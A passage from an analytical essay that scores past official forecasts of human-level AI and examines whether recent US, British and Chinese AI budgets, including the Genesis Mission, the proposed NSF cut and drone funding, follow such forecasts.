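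| DARPA's speech experts, 1971 | A machine can understand 1,000 words and misunderstand under 10 per cent of sentences | 1976 | The same figures | **Right.** Harpy misunderstood 5 per cent |
| Lighthill, 1972 | No general-purpose program in the twentieth century | 2000 | A program with human-scale knowledge of many subjects | **Right** |
| Lighthill, 1972 | The best chess programs play like experienced club amateurs | 1972 | The programs' strength at the time | **Right** |
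| Lighthill, 1972 | Robot-building will go on disappointing people, then lose prestige and money | 1997 | No general-purpose machine, and falling support | **Mixed.** No such machine, but support recovered in the 1980s |
| DARPA, 1983 | A vehicle will drive itself across country at up to 60 km/h | 1993 | The same speed and terrain | **Wrong.** DARPA cancelled the vehicle in 1988 |
| Schwartz, 1987 | More money will not turn current methods into general-purpose AI | None given, so 1997 | A general-purpose expert system in use | **Right** |
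| National Science and Technology Council, 2016 | General AI "very unlikely" within 20 years | October 2036 | A machine equals people across all cognitive tasks | **Open**, and much less safe than it looked |
| JASON, 2017 | "No present signs" of a revolution in AGI | None given, so January 2027 | One system does many kinds of intellectual work without redesign | **Mixed.** Fair in 2017, wrong as a guide to the next ten years |
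| JASON, 2017 | Policy limits self-driving cars more than technology does | 2017 | Driverless cars in public use soon after the law allows them | **Wrong** |
| Von der Leyen, 2025 | AI will approach human reasoning "already next year" | End of 2026 | AI matches skilled people at hard reasoning in several fields | **Right**, on a generous reading |

Officials were right in six of the nine cases with a clear result, and too optimistic in the other three. One of the three errors was JASON's claim about self-driving cars, which JASON contradicted later in the same report by describing snow, missing lane markings and careless children as unsolved problems. In Arizona, where the law put few obstacles in the way, Waymo did not open a fully driverless taxi service to the general public until October 2020.

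The sceptics therefore did well, at least until the 2010s, but they had the easier task. If human-level AI arrives in 2030, an official who said every year from 1956 to 2029 that it would not arrive within ten years will have been right 64 times out of 74, or 86 per cent of the time, without needing to know anything about computers. All ten errors will fall in the last ten years, when a government most needs a warning. A good record of predicting that human-level AI will not arrive soon is thus weak evidence that the next such prediction is right.

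Lighthill's remarks on chess were accurate as a description but misleading as a forecast. Feigenbaum, who was far more hopeful about AI, also put the programs of 1975 at ordinary club level. In 1997, at the end of the 25 years that Lighthill had written about, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion. JASON attributes this to a modest amount of chess knowledge and a huge amount of "blind, high-speed searching". The extra speed let the machine look only a few moves further ahead, as Lighthill's arithmetic implied, but that was enough to beat the champion.

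The council's forecast for 2036 may still come true, since Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. But the council's confidence looks misplaced even on Erdil's figures. A 20 per cent chance of rapid self-improvement before 2029 and a 50 per cent chance of full automation by 2040 are inconsistent with calling human-level AI very unlikely by 2036.

### What researchers were forecasting in 1973 and 1975

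Officials can reasonably say that they relied on the experts of their day, so it matters whether those experts were any more accurate. In 1973, the year the SRC published Lighthill's report, four researchers at Lockheed and the Stanford Research Institute ran a Delphi survey, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973) described machines as "still remote" from intelligence comparable to human thought. Lighthill had also used the word "remote", and he agreed with at least some people in the field he was criticising about how close human-level AI was.

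Firschein and colleagues' survey was better designed for a funder than most official reviews. They described hypothetical products and asked when each would exist as a prototype, when it would be on sale, and whether its uses were desirable. Anyone can check later whether a product is on sale, and a minister can decide whether it is worth funding without having an opinion about human-level AI.

In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, Michie (1973) reported a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists on how many years it would take to build a machine with the intelligence of an adult. He warned that there was no objective basis for such predictions and that he could only record opinions. A primitive but complete "working model" of an intelligent system seemed to him "not very far off". It would have to plan, recover from its mistakes, cope with complicated surroundings and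 learn from experience. Ten years later DARPA was starting a billion-dollar programme because no machine could do all of this. But Michie was right that learning general rules from examples was both the least understood ability and the most important. Today's systems acquire most of their knowledge this way.

In May 1975, weeks after Licklider told the AI laboratories what DARPA's new director wanted, Feigenbaum wrote a briefing on what AI researchers would do in the next five years. Some of his forecasts were very accurate. He expected programs that performed well in narrow parts of science and medicine, and these became the expert systems of the 1980s. He doubted that anyone would solve the problem of representing knowledge in a machine by 1980, and he expected a general "intelligent office assistant" to come well after that.

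He was too hopeful about almost everything more ambitious. He called automatic programming a problem "whose time has come", and thought that a program might be able to write a small computer's operating software from a scientist's description of what it should do. Programs that could do this took more than 40 years to arrive. He also predicted that researchers would understand human short-term memory so well that psychologists would lose interest in it, but they have not. He wrote that it was "inconceivable" for the field to keep building the knowledge in each program by hand, but developers of expert systems did so for another decade.

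Feigenbaum knew that wishful thinking could distort his forecasts. He also pointed out that DARPA's priorities would strongly affect events, which made "what should happen" as big a question as "what will happen". His briefing was partly an offer of work to a sponsor, since he suggested that with DARPA's encouragement, researchers could turn to interpreting sonar signals, one of the projects its director was asking for.

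Experts in the 1970s were no better than officials at predicting when large advances would come. Both groups predicted most accurately when the goal was narrow and a few years away, as with DARPA's speech targets.

### When a correct forecast is a bad reason to stop

A correct forecast can still lead to a bad funding decision, so accuracy alone does not settle how to use these judgements. Suppose that a technology will eventually be worth $10 billion a year but needs 25 years of research at $20 million a year. An adviser correctly tells the ministry that nothing useful will appear within ten years, and the ministry stops paying for ten years, then resumes. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, it saves at most about $150 million in today's money, but the technology arrives ten years late, and the lost benefits are worth about $23 billion. Even if the research had only a 5 per cent chance of success,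 the expected loss would be more than $1 billion.

Lighthill's forecast for the twentieth century was correct, but Britain's research council may still have been wrong to act on it. The council had to rebuild the subject after 1982, and keeping a few good groups going would have cost much less than the Alvey programme. This argument assumes that nobody else does the research. If American laboratories make the same discoveries at the same time and publish them, Britain loses much less by waiting, though it may still lose the people who could have used those discoveries.

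A correct judgement about one AI method can also harm another if officials apply it to the whole field. Schwartz was right that expert systems, which relied on hand-written rules, would not lead to a general-purpose machine. But according to JASON, researchers had the basic components of deep learning by the 1980s and lacked only the data and the hardware. An official who took the failure of expert systems to mean that all AI would fail would have cut funding for the approach that eventually worked. Schwartz avoided that mistake by starting new work on machine learning.

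A wrong forecast can also support a good decision. The Air Force's forecast date of 1980 was at least a decade too early, yet it helped Licklider make a good case for interactive computing. DARPA missed its date for the land vehicle, but the same programme produced useful work on speech and military planning. If the forecast made in 2016 turns out to be wrong, the council's advice to spend more on basic AI research will look better, because the research will have been more urgent than the council thought.

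JASON's advice similarly did little harm, because although JASON told the Pentagon to spend modestly on AGI, it also recommended investing in deep learning, which later produced the general systems. Even so, private companies built those systems, and the Pentagon now buys them. An office that had followed the advice closely would have been ready to use AI for particular tasks, but would have had few people thinking about what more general machines could do.

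### How much the scores can bear

Nine judgements, six of them correct, are too few to establish a rate. Even if the nine had been chosen at random, the result would be consistent with officials being right anywhere from about 30 to 93 per cent of the time. The sample is also skewed, because people remember ALPAC and Lighthill for the large cuts that followed, while a panel that advised a ministry to carry on as before has probably been largely forgotten. Two of the six correct judgements are Lighthill's, and one of those only described the chess programs of his day.

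The wording of the tests matters as much as the number of cases. ALPAC scores well if "useful" means useful to most readers, but badly if satisfying a few physicists is enough. Von der Leyen was right if a machine can "approach human reasoning" by excelling at mathematics and a few other subjects, but wrong if it has to reason as well as people in every kind of work. Using the second reading of both tests would reduce the officials' score from six out of nine to four. Anyone who writes such tests now also knows what happened, and a rule about dates cannot entirely remove that advantage.

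The National Science and Technology Council proposed a partial remedy in 2016. It recommended that a federal subcommittee keep a list of milestones, update it as knowledge advanced, and report to senior officials on progress towards them in the United States and abroad. It also saw value in surveying experts often enough to show when opinion was shifting. A regular record would have given later officials dated claims to check, including wrong ones that might otherwise be forgotten.

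## Whether today's budgets follow forecasts

Better forecasts can improve budgets only if the people who write budgets use them. If forecasts of human-level AI determined public spending, governments would limit spending while officials thought it was decades away, and increase it soon after they came to think it was near. Budget papers would give a date or probability for its arrival, or at least cite someone else's estimate. Governments would move money away from research that would be useful only after human-level AI arrived, and towards projects whose value depends on the date, such as secure computing centres that have to be ready before then.

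American budgets are the easiest to check, because agencies publish many of their requests with reasons and Congress responds in public.

### AI Next, a large programme without a short forecast

In September 2018 DARPA announced that it would spend more than $2 billion over several years on new and existing AI programmes, in a campaign called AI Next. Official advisers thought human-level AI was a long way off. In 2016 the National Science and Technology Council had called it very unlikely before 2036, and in 2017 JASON had advised the Pentagon to spend only modestly on research towards human-level AI.

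DARPA did not ask for those judgements to change. Its director, Steven Walker, justified the campaign by arguing that machines could not reason about context and that nobody could train them for every situation they might meet. DARPA also wanted practical gains, such as quicker vetting of people for security clearances and AI systems that are harder to fool. In the same year, the Pentagon opened a Joint Artificial Intelligence Center to put existing methods into military use.

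The $2 billion included programmes already under way, so it is unclear how much was new. If DARPA spread the money over five years, it came to $400 million a year, about 11 per cent of the agency's 2021 budget. That is still a large commitment from an agency whose advisers had just told it that human-level AI was far off. An agency can therefore have a big AI budget without a forecast that human-level AI is near, though such a forecast might make the budget bigger.

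Widder, Gururaja and Suchman offer an explanation in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (2024), a study of the Pentagon's calls for AI research proposals between 2007 and 2023. They describe a recurring "one small problem" argument, in which officials praise the progress so far, name a remaining obstacle, and treat it as grounds for further funding. On the broken-promises view, sponsors should instead lose patience when a machine still can't do what researchers promised. Walker's case for AI Next fits Widder and colleagues' description well.

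The study's evidence has a built-in bias, however. Every call for proposals has to name an unsolved problem, and an agency that gives up on a line of research issues no call. DARPA's decision in 1976 not to fund a second phase of speech research would have left no trace in a collection of calls like this one. So although the study is good evidence of how officials justify spending they want to continue, it is weak evidence of how often failure leads them to stop.

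### The Genesis Mission

By 2025 the heads of leading AI companies were predicting human-level AI within a few years, so budgets since then are a fairer test of whether funding follows forecasts. The Genesis Mission, led by the Department of Energy, applies AI to scientific research. *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Trump, 2025), the executive order that created it, described America as being in "a race for global technology dominance" in AI. The programme had no set budget at first. In March 2026 the department offered $293 million to teams working on more than 20 problems in fields such as advanced manufacturing, biotechnology and nuclear energy.

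On 22 July the administration announced a much larger sum, more than $5 billion from more than 15 agencies. Most of the reasons officials gave in the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) concern what they hope to do with AI soon, and don't depend on when a machine will equal people at everything. The health secretary wanted to find the causes of chronic disease, and the transport secretary wanted better journeys and stronger supply chains. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, spoke of using AI for discovery at a scale nobody else could match.

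Kratsios told a House committee that the $5 billion would come from the budgets of the NSF, NASA and other agencies, and that total federal research funding was set to fall in 2027, so the pledge was not simply an addition to science spending (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). The Pentagon was on course to contribute over $200 million in fiscal year 2026 and more than $1.3 billion in 2027, according to FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026). Congress had not yet passed a budget for 2027, so about a quarter of the $5 billion depended on future votes.

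The best evidence that expectations about AI influenced the programme comes from Darío Gil, the energy department official who leads it. In April he asked how fast "this revolution" was happening and how fast China was moving, and warned of surprises from which a country might not recover. *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026) quotes him as saying, "The only thing we don't have a luxury on is time." He was arguing for more government supercomputers, which take years to build.

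This resembles the case for preparing early, but Gil gave no date or probability and did not mention human-level AI. His argument would hold equally well if AI stopped improving and China learned to use it in laboratories first. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that the advantage will go to the country that spreads AI most effectively through its research and industry, whether or not it builds the best systems. On his view, the government should fund skills, infrastructure and links between universities and companies for many years.

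### The request to halve the National Science Foundation

While promoting AI for science, the White House asked Congress to cut the budget of the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main public funder of university computer science. The NSF had about $8.8 billion in both 2025 and 2026. For 2027 the White House requested $4.0 billion, a cut of about 55 per cent. Congress had refused a similar cut a year earlier.

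A forecast could justify such a cut, since major advances in computer science can take 15 years or more to reach mature use. If machines will be doing most research by 2035, a grant that trains a human scientist in 2027 may produce results too late. But one could equally argue from the same forecast that the last few years of human research are the most valuable, especially research on how to control such machines.

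Kratsios used neither argument when members of the House committee asked him about the NSF. He said that the agency had to be "more deliberative" about what it funded, and that fewer applicants were proposing groundbreaking ideas. This is a complaint about the quality of the research, and it doesn't depend on any forecast of human-level AI.

The NSF's AI funding has done better than the rest of its budget. At the July announcement the foundation committed more than $400 million to 20 test beds for Genesis experiments, and another $100 million to preparing scientific data for AI. If the NSF paid for the test beds in a single year, they would take about 5 per cent of its 2026 budget but 10 per cent of the budget requested for 2027. According to Liu, Asad Ramzanali, who was a science official in the Biden administration, welcomed the energy department's $293 million for Genesis in April but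 worried that it came alongside a deep cut to the NSF. He pointed out that the NSF had paid for decades of the research behind today's systems, and that the next advances might come from biologists, mathematicians or cognitive scientists as well as AI researchers.

A House subcommittee proposed $7 billion for 2027, according to *House panel reins in Trump's proposed cuts to science funding* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026). That would still be a 20 per cent cut, more than Congress accepted for 2026.

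### The $55 billion request for autonomous weapons

The largest request linked to AI was for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a small Pentagon office that develops and buys drones and other uncrewed weapons. The Pentagon asked for about $55 billion for the group in fiscal year 2027, some 240 times the roughly $225 million it had in 2026. The money would cover buying equipment, research, training and maintenance across all the services, according to Fox News' *Pentagon Request Jumps From $225M To $55B For Drones*, so the request is not a measure of AI research funding.

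The Pentagon's reason was that cheap drones were overwhelming expensive defences in Ukraine and the Middle East, and American forces and their allies were firing costly interceptors at much cheaper targets. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, gave a second reason at a Senate hearing on 19 May, The Cipher Brief reported. He said the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons needed updating because of what adversaries could do and what the United States had learned in its war with Iran. He wanted machines that could hunt for mines in the Strait of Hormuz, and interceptors in space that could hit a Chinese missile within 90 seconds of its launch.

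To request $55 billion for autonomous weapons, officials had to judge that the weapons would work within a few years. But they could have made the same request even if they thought human-level AI was a century away, because a drone can find its own way to a ship without being able to write a contract or prove a theorem.

At the same hearing Elissa Slotkin, a Democratic senator from Michigan, asked why a government so concerned with beating China was letting Nvidia sell China advanced AI chips. Michael replied that the White House had decided to allow chips two versions behind the best, in the hope that Chinese developers would stay dependent on American technology. He put the American lead at six to 12 months. On this issue, at least, the White House was not acting as though it believed the shortest forecasts of human-level AI. Its policy might be sensible if AI is an ordinary industry in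 which market share matters for decades, but it is much harder to defend if human-level AI is a few years away and the first country to build it gains a lasting advantage.

### What Congress did with the requests

The White House wanted $350 billion of its 2027 defence spending to come from a separate bill, passed through reconciliation, a process that lets the Senate pass a bill with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. According to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), the $350 billion included $53.6 billion for the Pentagon's "Drone Dominance" initiative, which appears to be nearly all of the $55 billion for drones.

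The Republican-led House Appropriations Committee called this approach "risky and uncoordinated" and included only $1 billion for the autonomous warfare group in its ordinary defence bill, according to MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill*. Senate Republicans offered the group an extra $3 billion so that more of its work would have regular funding, according to *Defense, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of the Senate's version.

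The senators wanted more drones, and the reasons they gave in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* concerned how to pay for weapons. They wanted "steady, predictable, and consistent funding increases" instead of one-time sums, because companies will not build factories for a customer whose funding may end the next year. They also noted that almost a year after Congress passed the previous reconciliation law, the government had committed only half of the defence money in it. They criticised the military for adopting new technology too slowly.

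The table compares the two requests with what the House proposed.

| | Autonomous warfare group | NSF |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal year 2026 | $225 million | About $8.8 billion |
| Requested for 2027 | About $55 billion | $4.0 billion |
| House proposal for 2027 | $1 billion | $7 billion |

The White House wanted to multiply one budget and halve the other, but House members moved both back towards the previous year's level. Their numbers were closer to the 2026 figures than to the White House's requests. This is usual in American budgeting, so even a president who was convinced by a forecast would have trouble changing funding to match it within a year.

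Events unrelated to AI then delayed both decisions. The 2027 fiscal year began on 1 October without a budget, and a stopgap law was keeping spending at roughly 2026 levels until 11 December, according to Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026). In November voters gave the Democrats control of both chambers from January, and several senators said they would support a further stopgap only if none of the money could go to the war with Iran. On 5 December Russell Vought, the White House budget director, conceded that the extra defence money would not come through reconciliation next year, though he still hoped to find it through "different vehicles", as Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path To Get $1.5 Trillion Defense* reports. If he fails, the group will lose nearly all of its requested increase even though no one in Congress has doubted that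 its machines would work.

The Pentagon also made its request before it had the forecast that Congress ordered in section 1535, which is due in January 2027.

### The order that renamed AI

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), an executive order that replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across the executive branch. Most writing on AI uses "superintelligence" to mean a machine that surpasses the best human minds in virtually every field, which is a higher standard than human-level AI. The order could therefore look like an official announcement that such machines had arrived.

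Trump makes no such claim in the order's text, which the Hindustan Times reproduced in *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. He wrote that today's systems "far exceed" what people imagined when the field got its name, and that they "increasingly represent" a new era. But he defined super intelligence as whatever the law already calls artificial intelligence. That covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set, including a program that recommends films.

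The change was mainly about image. Trump had told the United Nations a week earlier that "artificial" made the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. The Hindustan Times links the order to public hostility to AI. In one poll, 71 per cent of Americans wanted stricter limits on the technology and 73 per cent would oppose a new data centre in their community.

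The order does not shift any funding. It leaves existing contracts and grants unchanged, and its implementation depends on funds that Congress has already provided. The only cost it assigns is for publishing the order, which the White House science office pays.

The executive order that renamed AI "super intelligence" could affect budgets later, because it gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition of the new term that reflects the technology's new abilities. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence" And Signals Potential Federal Legislative* (2026) points out that several laws authorising research at the NSF and the energy department refer to artificial intelligence. If Congress replaced that term with "super intelligence" and defined it as systems that outperform people, a modest program that reads X-rays might no longer qualify for a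 grant, and companies would have a strong incentive to say that their products surpassed human experts.

Budgets seem unlikely to follow forecasts for now. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, guaranteed that Congress would not use the term "superintelligence" from next year, except for the most advanced models that come close to deserving it. California's governor ordered state agencies to keep using "AI". Federal agencies mostly follow the rebrand, but inconsistently. When the energy department announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science", half of the 12 projects it listed still had "AI" in their names.

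More immediately, official statements have become harder to interpret. On 5 December Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, asked Congress to help American companies "leapfrog in superintelligence or risk peril", according to Yeni Şafak's *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget*. A year earlier this would have been the clearest case of a senior official asking for money because of a forecast. Now he may have meant only AI in general, since his department is under orders to call AI "superintelligence". Later counts of how often budget papers mention superintelligence will therefore show a sharp rise in the autumn of 2026, but that rise will not be evidence that officials' expectations changed.

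### The same forecast as a reason for a ban

Some legislators who take short forecasts seriously want less AI development. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026). The bill has not become law. In early December Sanders called AI a "national emergency" and again asked Congress for a pause and a ban.

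People who agree on a forecast can still want opposite policies. Suppose two senators both think there is a 40 per cent chance of superintelligence within five years if development continues. One believes it would make the country $1 trillion richer, so she expects an average gain of $400 billion and will vote for a bigger programme. The other accepts that figure but also sees a one in ten chance that people would lose control of the machines, at a cost of $20 trillion. His expected loss from that is 0.4 × 0.1 × $20 trillion, or $800 billion, which is twice the expected gain, so he will vote for a ban.

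Suppose one person favours a government AI programme and another favours a ban. If both raised their estimate of the chance that human-level AI will arrive soon to 80 per cent, each would want their preferred policy more. A shorter forecast makes the decision more important, but it doesn't determine whether a government should spend money to build such machines, prepare for them or prevent them. Knowing only that officials have shortened their forecasts therefore isn't enough to predict whether AI budgets will rise.

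### Dates in British and Chinese plans

Governments outside the United States also attach dates to AI spending, but these are usually deadlines for targets they control. In its 2017 *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*, China's State Council set the goal of making China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan. Officials can pursue this goal without any opinion about when machines will match people.

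In August 2024 Britain's new Labour government shelved £1.3 billion of planned spending on computing, including £800 million for a supercomputer at the University of Edinburgh. Ministers said their Conservative predecessors had announced the projects without setting aside the money. In January 2025 the government published the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, written by the technology investor Matt Clifford, and agreed to expand public computing for AI research twentyfold by 2030. That June it committed up to £750 million to a supercomputer at Edinburgh after all.

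AI improved a good deal between the two decisions, which may have made ministers keener to fund it. But they attributed the cut to a shortage of money and justified the new spending by the need for economic growth. As with the EU's seven-year budget, the amounts seem to have depended more on public finances and economic policy than on any forecast of when human-level AI would arrive.

### Whether a government could still cause a winter

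Governments now provide a small share of the money in AI. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together spent about $410 billion on capital investment in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...* (2026). At that rate, they spend an amount equal to the Genesis Mission's $5 billion in four and a half days. The cut that the White House wanted to make to the NSF's budget across all sciences equals about 1.2 per cent of the four companies' investment.

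The comparison is rough, because the companies' total includes warehouses and ordinary cloud computing, and most of it pays for buildings and equipment rather than research. Even so, the largest companies depend far less on government money than the leading laboratories of the 1960s, which relied on DARPA. If the American government cancelled all its AI grants, these companies would see little effect for years.

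University researchers would feel a deep cut immediately. A researcher at the University of North Carolina told Liu that his computer science department was taking only three new graduate researchers because it lacked funds, and that many professors had recruited nobody the previous year. That limit dates from 2024, before the recent budget requests, so they cannot have caused it, but it shows how vulnerable such departments are to funding shortages. Because companies underinvest in basic research, a deep cut could also slow the whole field, perhaps 15 years later, if people are still doing the research by then.

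A government has stronger ways to slow AI than withholding grants. It could pass a ban like the one Sanders and Casar want, or refuse permission for data centres and power lines. It can also act against a single company. In 2026, after Anthropic refused to allow every lawful military use of its models, the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk and told the armed services to stop using them. The Cipher Brief reports that the White House then overruled the Pentagon so that the National Security Agency could keep its contract.

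Governments would also find it hard to end an AI winter that investors had started. In the early 1980s DARPA could revive American AI research with a programme costing about $100 million a year. If the four companies halved their investment, a government would need $205 billion a year to replace the lost half, about 23 times the NSF's entire budget.
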